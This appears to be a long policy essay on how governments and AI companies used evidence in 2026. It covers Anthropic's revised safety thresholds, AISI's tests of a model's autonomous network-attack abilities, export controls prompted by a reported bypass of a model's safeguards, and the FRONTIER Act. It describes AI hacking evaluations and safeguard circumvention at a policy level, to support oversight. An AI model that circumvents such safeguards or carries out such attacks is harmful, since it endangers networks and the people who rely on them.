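Anthropic's commitment had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second widened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was firmer. They disliked the rewrite at first, but came to prefer it to pausing and falling behind, or to keeping the promise and using the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk.

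The critics are right that Anthropic dropped the commitments as they were about to bind, and Karnofsky's own timeline supports this. But he is probably also right that the company would not have kept the commitments. Either way, a voluntary promise to stop gives policymakers only weak evidence that a company will stop, especially if stopping would be expensive and its rivals would carry on.

### The next threshold

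Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it made clear that it could still choose to pause in any circumstances. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews of risk reports. A revision in May changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

The threshold for automated AI research has been the most troublesome. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the speed-up. The April revision specified that progress in capabilities must double, since researchers can become twice as productive without that happening. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress level, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway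 acceleration.

A precise number did not settle the dispute, which Zinner (2026) follows in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

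On 10 November, in a document for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Expectations matter here because, as Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing forecasts for future models.

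This episode gives both sides some support. Karnofsky had predicted that honest reporting would be easier once a finding no longer triggered drastic consequences, and within nine months Anthropic declared a threshold met before its current models had clearly met it. But METR's published doubts may also have made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent. The declaration now requires much less than it would have under the old policy, which by Karnofsky's account would have required a pause or slowdown. Anthropic must now work on its goals for security research, keep and analyse central records of its AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly.

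Anthropic has met at least one of its non-binding goals. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, judging by its own comparison. This fits Karnofsky's argument that companies work harder towards ambitious goals they can reach than towards ones they can't.

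At the end of November, Anthropic went further than its policy required by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This isn't the pause in development that Karnofsky had argued against, and Anthropic's chief executive still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But the release pause shows that a company can take a costly step alone without having committed to it in advance. It is too early to tell whether others will treat it as a warning or an opportunity.

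### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is ambiguous, nobody can meet a demanding standard of proof, so whoever has to meet it usually loses. This is why the burden of proof matters so much in arguments about AI policy.

Some people would wait for evidence of real-world harm before requiring anything expensive. They can point to a poor record of prediction. Experts expected AI to more than double novices' success in the laboratory trial, but it made no significant difference. In its first policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't call for them. A legislature that made the same mistake might have taken years to correct it. In 2024 the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of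 the chance of an AI catastrophe were too unreliable to guide policy. Lawmakers can learn from real incidents which step of an attack AI made easier and aim a rule at that step.

Waiting for clearer evidence is often sensible for common harms from which society can recover, such as fraud. It works badly for rare disasters, because the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself.

Another view is that developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. Karnofsky says that if governments had the political will, he would recommend a system inspired by the American drug regulator, in which companies can choose how to make their case. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, a developer whose model could help novices make weapons would need a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to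 cause a catastrophe. Good safeguards could meet this standard even for a model with extensive knowledge of virology.

The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they control the evidence. They have the models and the usage records, choose which studies to fund, and profit from a release. They will want to resolve ambiguity if it blocks a release, but they have much less reason to pay for a trial that could produce bad news if they can release the model anyway.

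But a strict standard could keep useful models off the market indefinitely, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. People would lose whatever medical research or security work those models would have done, and this loss is harder to see than an accident. The standard would also recreate the pressure Karnofsky described, since a company that reported an unfavorable result would be unable to sell its model. An independent body would have to judge the evidence, and preferably commission some of it.

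A third group would begin with measures that produce evidence. In June 2025 a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and that governments set up a system for reporting incidents. It also argued that evidence includes modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as well as observed harm, just as people can know that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

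These measures cost relatively little, and people who disagree about other policies can support them. Those who want to wait for real harm need a way to detect it, and those who want developers to prove safety need somebody able to check the proof. But collecting evidence doesn't itself protect anyone. The biological evidence was still ambiguous after a $1.9 million trial, and a government that always asks for another study would delay its decision indefinitely.

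*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies did in the 1980s. It also argues that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and new kinds of harm have no record. A high standard of evidence therefore leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, even if everyone is sincere.

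The history is a reason to look closely at who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence on AI is already good enough. By the mid-1960s, the link between smoking and lung cancer was well established. The evidence that AI helps novices make weapons is much weaker, and some of the people who say so have no product to protect. To tell caution from delay, policymakers can ask people who want more evidence what finding would change their minds, and whether they support the measures needed to get it. Casper and colleagues also want more evidence. They propose 15 regulatory goals for helping governments find and study AI risks, so in practice their position is close to the California group's.

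The burden of proof can differ from one measure to another. It seems reasonable to expect a developer to show why it doesn't need a simple filter that it could remove a month later. Somebody who wants to halt a model's development for a year should have to provide much more evidence. Anthropic was right to add filters in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out danger, but the same evidence would have been a poor basis for demanding a worldwide pause.

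### When to wait for another study

Even people who agree about the burden of proof may disagree about whether to wait for a study that is already planned. Waiting is worthwhile only if the study might change the decision, and if the better decision is worth more than what officials give up in the meantime:

wait if: chance that the result changes the decision × value of the change > expected loss from not acting while waiting

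Suppose a nine-month laboratory trial tests a model that officials think has a 10% chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier example. The safeguard still costs $200 million a year and prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year if the model is dangerous, so it is worth requiring when the probability of danger is above 4%. Suppose also that harmless models produce a positive result 5% of the time. The next table compares a large trial with a small one. The small trial has a 36% chance of detecting a real effect, the same chance that Active Site's trial had of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

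| | Chance of a positive result if the model is dangerous | Belief after a positive result | Belief after a negative result | Could the result change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial | 80% | 64% | 2.3% | Yes, if it is negative |
| Small trial | 36% | 44% | 7% | No |

Whether a study can change a decision depends on how sure officials need to be before acting. There is no point in waiting for the small trial, because officials would require the safeguard whatever it found, though the trial might still be worth running for other reasons. If they needed to be 40% sure before acting, the trial could matter, since a positive result would take them just above that level.

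The large trial has about an 88% chance of a negative result, which would lead officials to drop the safeguard. Dropping it would save about $86 million a year, after allowing for the remaining 2.3% chance of danger, so the trial's expected value is about $75 million a year. But if officials went without the safeguard during the nine-month wait, they would give up its expected net benefit of $300 million a year, or $225 million over the nine months. The trial's result would have to stay relevant for three years to make up for this.

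Officials can usually do better by requiring the safeguard now, running the trial at the same time, and dropping the safeguard if the result is negative. They then get the benefit of the trial without the nine months of exposure. Waiting is better only if introducing the safeguard has a large, unrecoverable one-off cost. In this example, that cost would have to exceed about $257 million, which is more than the safeguard costs to run for a year. A company might face a large one-off cost if it has to build its filters from scratch, but would not if it already runs them on other models.

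### Nine months of new models

The calculation so far assumes that the trial tests the model that worries officials. By the time the trial ends in nine months, developers will probably have released several better ones. If the time horizon for AI hacking keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will be nearly four times as long by then. AI's biological capabilities may improve at a different rate, but the same problem arises.

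A negative result goes out of date quickly. After the large trial, officials would put the probability that the old model is dangerous at 2.3%. If there is even a 2% chance that a newer model has gained the capability, the probability for that model is back above 4%, and they should keep the safeguard. If the chance is 10%, the probability is about 12%, which is higher than when the trial began. A positive result lasts much longer, since a newer model is unlikely to be worse at helping novices. A long trial is therefore more useful for justifying new safeguards than for justifying removing them.

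Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting with a model that isn't public yet, adding newer models during the trial, or reporting early results for each stage. They can also use the trial to check the quick tests, as METR proposed in its essay, and then rely on the best ones for each new model. Officials who commission a nine-month trial should ask for at least one of these measures, or the result may describe only models that few people still use.

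Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025. If it had waited for the laboratory trial, it would have gone about nine months without the new safeguards and then received an ambiguous result about older models. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, because the burden of the safeguards was reasonable and the company could loosen them later.

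### What can be reversed

The answer changes when the action can't be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't retrieve them if the trial later finds large uplift. It should therefore wait until the trial is over before publishing, even though a developer of a hosted model should not wait. The model may be out of date by then. The developer could instead offer it through its own servers for those nine months, with filters on, and publish the weights if the result is reassuring.

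Laws are somewhere in between. A legislature can repeal a law but seldom does so quickly, and companies will have spent money to comply with it. If a bill will take two years to pass anyway, a nine-month trial can finish before the final vote, so legislators lose nothing by starting now. If they are about to vote on expensive, permanent requirements, it may be worth waiting for a good trial. If they are voting on a requirement to report incidents, they have little reason to wait, because the trial is unlikely to change their minds and the reports would help them interpret its results.

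## What governments and companies have done with findings

On 13 April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. Two days later, British ministers cited the results in a letter to business leaders. By August, Anthropic had restricted the model, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and hacking, and the American government had briefly cut off access to two of the model's successors. Only some of these steps were based on AISI's findings.

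### The Mythos evaluation

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that runs from exploring a company network to taking it over completely. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

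Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a single success shows that the model can do the task, and even a 7% rate would be worrying, because attackers can keep trying.

AISI qualified the result. The network had no security team and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems without human help, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

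Finishing The Last Ones is little evidence that a model endangers a bank with a good security team. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a model that could beat only undefended networks would probably have finished it at least once too. If anything, a model that could beat the bank's defenders should have finished this undefended network more often than three times in ten.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first. Its performance on the ranges was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

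In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress by itself, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so within about a month a second company had matched the April result.

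### Which responses the evaluation prompted

| Date in 2026 | Response | Known link to AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners | None, and AISI published six days later |
| 15 April | British ministers write to business leaders | The ministers cite it |
| The following week | Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes to operators of essential services | Ofcom cites it |
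| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The order mentions no model or evaluation |
| 12 June | The US government puts export controls on two newer Anthropic models | None, and a report of a way round one model's safeguards came first |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None |

AISI calls its April work on Mythos Preview "pre-deployment testing", so Anthropic may have known the results before it decided how to release the model. But Anthropic also had strong evidence of its own. It says the model has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software.

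It is harder to tell what prompted the American order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says Anthropic's development of Mythos triggered it. *New AI Executive Order*, by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), says it followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. AISI's evaluation was one such report, but neither source singles it out. PPC Land reports that the day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos.

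Other policies happened to come at about the same time. The British government reconfirmed its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the King's Speech on 13 May, a month after the evaluation, but ministers had already planned the bill.

### The letter to British businesses

In *AI cyber threats* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told businesses that AI models were starting to do work that used to take rare expertise. They said this was changing who could carry out the most serious attacks, which have so far depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They also passed on AISI's estimate of how fast hacking capabilities were growing, which Quinn reports as a doubling every four months.

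The ministers asked for very little that was new. According to the business group CBI's *Building cyber resilience*, they asked company leaders to treat cyber risk as a top priority, adopt recognised standards such as the government's existing Cyber Essentials scheme, and follow guidance from bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's report similarly recommended regular security updates, strong access controls and thorough logging.

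The ministers' advice fit the evidence well, since AISI had shown a danger to weakly defended networks and the ministers asked companies to strengthen their defences. The advice would have been sound even if AISI had been wrong about Mythos. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites Verizon's yearly study of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, 31% of which began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American government lists as known to be used by attackers, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

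The wording of the warnings was less consistent than the advice. According to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*, the ministers cited AISI as finding Mythos "substantially more capable". A week later, Ofcom described the same evaluation as finding the model "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, though it also called this a clear escalation. AISI's figures can support either word. The average number of steps completed rose moderately, from 16 to 22, while the number of completed attacks rose from none to three. Officials who had seen only one letter might have updated by quite different amounts depending on which one they saw, so quoting the figures would have helped.

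Financial regulators moved more slowly. In May, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risk and planned to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges. The slower pace seems right for companies with security teams, because AISI's evaluation provided almost no evidence about such companies.

### Why restricting a model needs better evidence

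Patching software and restricting a model have very different costs if a finding turns out to be overstated. Suppose a company can patch faster for $1 million a year. It expects this to prevent $1.5 million a year in losses from ordinary attacks, and another $3 million if AI attackers are as capable as the tests suggest. Faster patching would save the company money even if there were no chance that AI attackers were that capable.

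Suppose that keeping a new model from the public for two months costs its developer and users $500 million, and prevents $5 billion of expected harm if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. By the rule used earlier for safeguards, the restriction is worth imposing only if the probability of danger is above 10%. If another company already sells an equally capable model, attackers can use that one instead, so the restriction might prevent only $1 billion of harm. The probability would then have to be above 50%.

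These numbers are hypothetical, and a hurried patch can break a working system. Even so, a company that patched too eagerly in April 2026 would have been safer from ordinary criminals.

### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. These included technology, security and financial companies and open-source organisations, and Anthropic later added others that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool.

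The restriction suited the evidence well, mainly because the case for it didn't depend on how the model would do against a good security team. A previously unknown flaw in widely used software is dangerous wherever that software runs. The claim of "thousands" of flaws came from Anthropic, which had a product to promote, and outsiders couldn't check most of it while the flaws remained secret. But the partners were reviewing the findings, so it would have been hard to exaggerate for long.

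Anthropic also narrowed the restriction as it built better safeguards. On 9 June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that redirected certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It released Claude Mythos 5 the same day, but only to selected defenders and providers of critical software. This approach restricted ordinary users much less than withholding a whole model, but it depended on the safeguards working.

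Once GPT-5.5 had similar results in May, the time this bought defenders also depended on how careful OpenAI was.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours before. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. According to Roll Call (2026), the administration also reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

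In these accounts, the argument for the shorter period was the burden on companies, and none mentions new evidence about the models as a reason. Still, 30 days is a reasonable length for a basic test. Charnock and colleagues propose at least 20 business days, about four weeks, for even the simplest level of outside access. Fourteen days would have given evaluators half of that. The 30 days also end when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, which may be before public release.

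Much of the order deals with defence. It gave officials 30 days to begin strengthening federal computer systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also set up a clearinghouse, which the White House launched in mid-July. Through it, the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws, check which are real and decide which patches to distribute first. If AI models are finding thousands of flaws, identifying the serious ones would be worthwhile even if no criminal ever used a model like Mythos.

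The part about new models requires more trust, because the tests are classified and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". The White House text says nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything.

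Voluntary early access to new models is a modest response, and AISI's results alone would have justified it. It produces evidence, takes some of developers' time and can stop at any point. But the order sets no consequence for a bad result. If the NSA found that a model could break into well-defended networks, the developer could still legally release it unless the government used some other power.

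### Export controls and GPT-5.6

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did use another power, putting export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using them. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

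Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Unlike AISI's, this finding concerned who could access the model's abilities and provided little new evidence about what those abilities were.

How much weight officials should have given the finding depends on how common such weaknesses are. If skilled researchers can bypass the safeguards of most models, one more bypass hardly distinguishes Fable 5 from models that stayed on sale. But Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos, so bypassing its safeguards could expose more dangerous abilities than bypassing those of a weaker model. The chief executive of a security company, who had seen the research, told Fortune (2026) that it wasn't geared towards offensive purposes.

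Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman describe concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. A rule about nationality fits that concern better than it fits ordinary crime, since an American criminal could have used the same trick. But the suspension covered everyone, so it also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws.

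On the public evidence, the controls were too broad. A request to fix the weakness within a few days, or to send more hacking requests to the weaker model in the meantime, would have affected users much less. The government may have had better evidence in secret, but outsiders can't tell because, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it never published the order.

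Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and told the government who was taking part. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government wanted to approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

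The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without any law behind it, because companies saw what happened to Anthropic and will do as the government asks. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written two weeks earlier that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

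The critics are probably right that companies no longer feel free to refuse, though two cases in one month are not yet enough to show an established system. The arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect, because a licensing law would normally set out what a company has to show and how it can appeal. OpenAI waited 12 days for a decision, and nobody has published a test result that explains why it had to wait or why it could then go ahead.

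### The framework since August

Officials finished the voluntary testing scheme by its 1 August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026) also reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they wouldn't say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House planned to discuss it with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

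Later reports added little. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that at the end of August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. In October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent criticisms. The Federation of American Scientists adds that officials have published no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get a model early.

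AISI still publishes test results and its American counterpart doesn't, so it matters whether developers can share models with foreign governments. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the framework hasn't stopped developers from working with the institute.

Secrecy also limits what the public can infer from a release. If a developer releases a model after 30 days of government testing, this should reassure people only to the extent that the government would have found a serious danger and stopped the release. Suppose the probability of danger is 10% before testing, and the government would not stop a harmless model in either case. A release would lower that probability to about 2% if the government would have stopped 80% of dangerous models, but only to about 9% if it would have stopped 10% of them. Because the scheme is voluntary and its threshold is classified, outsiders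 can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

On 30 September, the administration made a separate, public agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and strong internal controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the agreement's central goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of December. The agreement isn't legally binding, but outsiders will be able to check in January whether the companies have hired their auditors, which is more than they can check about the August framework.

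### How often findings lead to action

Mythos attracted far more attention than most findings do. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public responses to evaluations by government institutes, academics and independent testers. They collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

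Most of those findings didn't need a response. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They could trace 40 of these (19%) into government policy, but only one led to binding action.

The researchers then looked at how companies responded to 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was in proportion to the risk and the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%).

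Anyone can check whether a company's action meets this definition. A company can't get credit for a vague promise, or for an improvement it would have made anyway and later linked to an outside report. But the definition misses every fix that a company made quietly or announced without saying what prompted it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, one of the most substantial steps any developer took in 2026, would probably not count as a response to AISI's evaluation, because it came before AISI published and Anthropic didn't attribute it to AISI.

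The 14% of findings with a public response therefore combines two unknown numbers:

share with a public response = share acted on × share of those actions that the company publishes and credits

| If companies publish and credit this share of their actions | They acted on | Chance that they acted on a finding with no public response |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 0% |
| Half | 28% | 16% |
| A quarter | 56% | 49% |

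Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. If companies acted on more than half of the significant findings, they must have dealt with at least 65 of the 154 without reporting it in a way the researchers could count. That is possible, because companies often have good reasons not to describe how someone got round a safeguard, and they replace models so often that a new version may fix a problem before anyone writes about it. The 86% is good evidence that the public usually can't see what a company did about a finding, but much weaker evidence that the company did nothing.

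This objection applies less to the figure for governments, because binding rules are normally public. However, one binding action among 211 findings isn't necessarily too few, because many findings were probably too narrow or uncertain to justify a law, and nonbinding steps such as the British letter can be the right response. The export controls on Fable 5 were binding, but they followed research at a company, so they may fall outside the types of report the study covered.

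The study also leaves out what companies do about their own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that companies ran 68% of them internally. Some outside evaluators also received money from the developers whose models they tested. A developer is more likely to hear about a problem from its own staff than from an outsider, and it can fix the problem before the system card appears. Companies may therefore respond to findings more often than the Belfer figures suggest.

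Casper and colleagues compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. Even voluntary procedures could remove much of the uncertainty about the 86%. For each significant finding, a developer could publish a sentence saying whether it accepted the finding and whether it had acted on it, without details that would help an attacker.

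## Rules that can be revised as findings arrive

In June 2026 the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 under an order it never published, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly what finding justified the restriction or what would end it. An if-then rule settles those questions before a finding arrives. The main bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains an unusually detailed one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July, with Democrats among the co-sponsors. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still showed it in committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

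### The parts of an if-then rule

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This emergency power has all seven parts that such a rule needs, though each can fail.

| Part | In the FRONTIER Act | How this part can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The wording is too vague to predict, or too narrow to cover a new danger |
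| Who certifies it | The Secretary, sometimes after a referral from a licensed evaluator | The certifier depends on the developer's money or a politician's favor |
| Deadline | An evaluator that finds such a risk must refer it within 72 hours | Time runs out before anyone finishes testing |
| Response | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | It is so costly that nobody wants to make the finding |
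| Appeal | A fast hearing, then a federal court | It comes too late to help the developer, or it delays action for too long |
| Review date | A provisional order ends after 45 days, a final one after 90 | Officials are too busy to renew an order that is still needed |
| Conditions for relaxing | Each order must state them | Nobody can meet them |

A model that broke into a simulated network wouldn't meet the bill's definition on that evidence alone, because the test shows a capability, while the definition requires a "foreseeable and material" risk. Officials would also need a threat model. The bill doesn't say how probable the risk must be, so two Secretaries could judge the same evidence differently. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must apply them before making a full finding. This should make decisions more consistent, but a Secretary who wants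 more discretion has a reason not to publish any methods.

The evaluators are private organizations that the Commerce Department would license. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. Although the bill clearly defines the conditions for action, a referral from an evaluator doesn't oblige the Secretary to act. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and must consult the department's AI security chief but can ignore the advice.

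Deadlines are a problem when a rule allows a release unless somebody objects in time. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) full staged procedure can take longer than the 30 days Executive Order 14409 allows, and outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week.

In the earlier example, the government would have stopped 80% of dangerous models, so a release lowered the probability of danger from 10% to about 2%. If half-finished tests would lead the government to stop only 30% of them, a release would lower the probability only to about 7%. In both cases, the public sees that the model came out and nobody objected.

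A better rule would treat "unfinished" as a separate result. It might trigger an automatic two-week extension, during which the developer could release the model with its hacking abilities disabled. The time limit should run from when evaluators get working access, or a developer could gain by handing the model over late. There should be only one extension, because otherwise a slow evaluator could hold up the full release without finding anything.

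The FRONTIER Act also puts the government under time pressure. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and only after ruling on any appeal hearing the developer has asked for. If the hearing is still going on day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue another without materially different facts. This would give a developer a reason to drag out the hearing, so the hearing needs its own firm deadline.

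The response has to be proportionate, or the people making the finding will feel the pressure that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. The bill handles this fairly well. Officials can limit an order to certain uses or users, or have it apply only until the developer adds a named safeguard. If a finding is about hacking, they could restrict only the model's use for hacking. An order also covers later versions of the model and, unless officials specify otherwise, new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer can't avoid the order by renaming the model.

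Under the bill, defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In the earlier hypothetical, keeping a model from the public for two months cost $500 million, or about $8 million a day. A $10 million daily fine would slightly exceed that, but the bill's ordinary fine of $1 million a day is low enough that a company could treat it as a fee for releasing the model.

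### Laws that governments can already revise

The European Union has the most flexible system, at least on paper. The AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the computing threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' ministers object within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also decide that a particular model below the threshold poses systemic risk.

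A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to add the model to its systemic-risk list. The Commission can also investigate, ask the developer to reduce the risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. The Act gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. A developer whose model is listed can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision.

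The code of practice is easier to change than the Act because it isn't a law. Developers who sign it agree to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year. Developers who don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

California's Senate Bill 53 also has an annual review, but a weaker one. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but only the legislature can make the changes. Developers must also review their own frameworks every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The law does not let the state stop a release because of a bad test result.

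New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on the same day. The legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped the ban and was much closer to California's law. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and publish yearly reports.

Annual reviews are slow compared with the technology. If the time horizon for AI hacking keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about sixfold between annual reviews. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of which developers and models it covers only every two years, and at that rate the horizon would grow about 34-fold between reviews.

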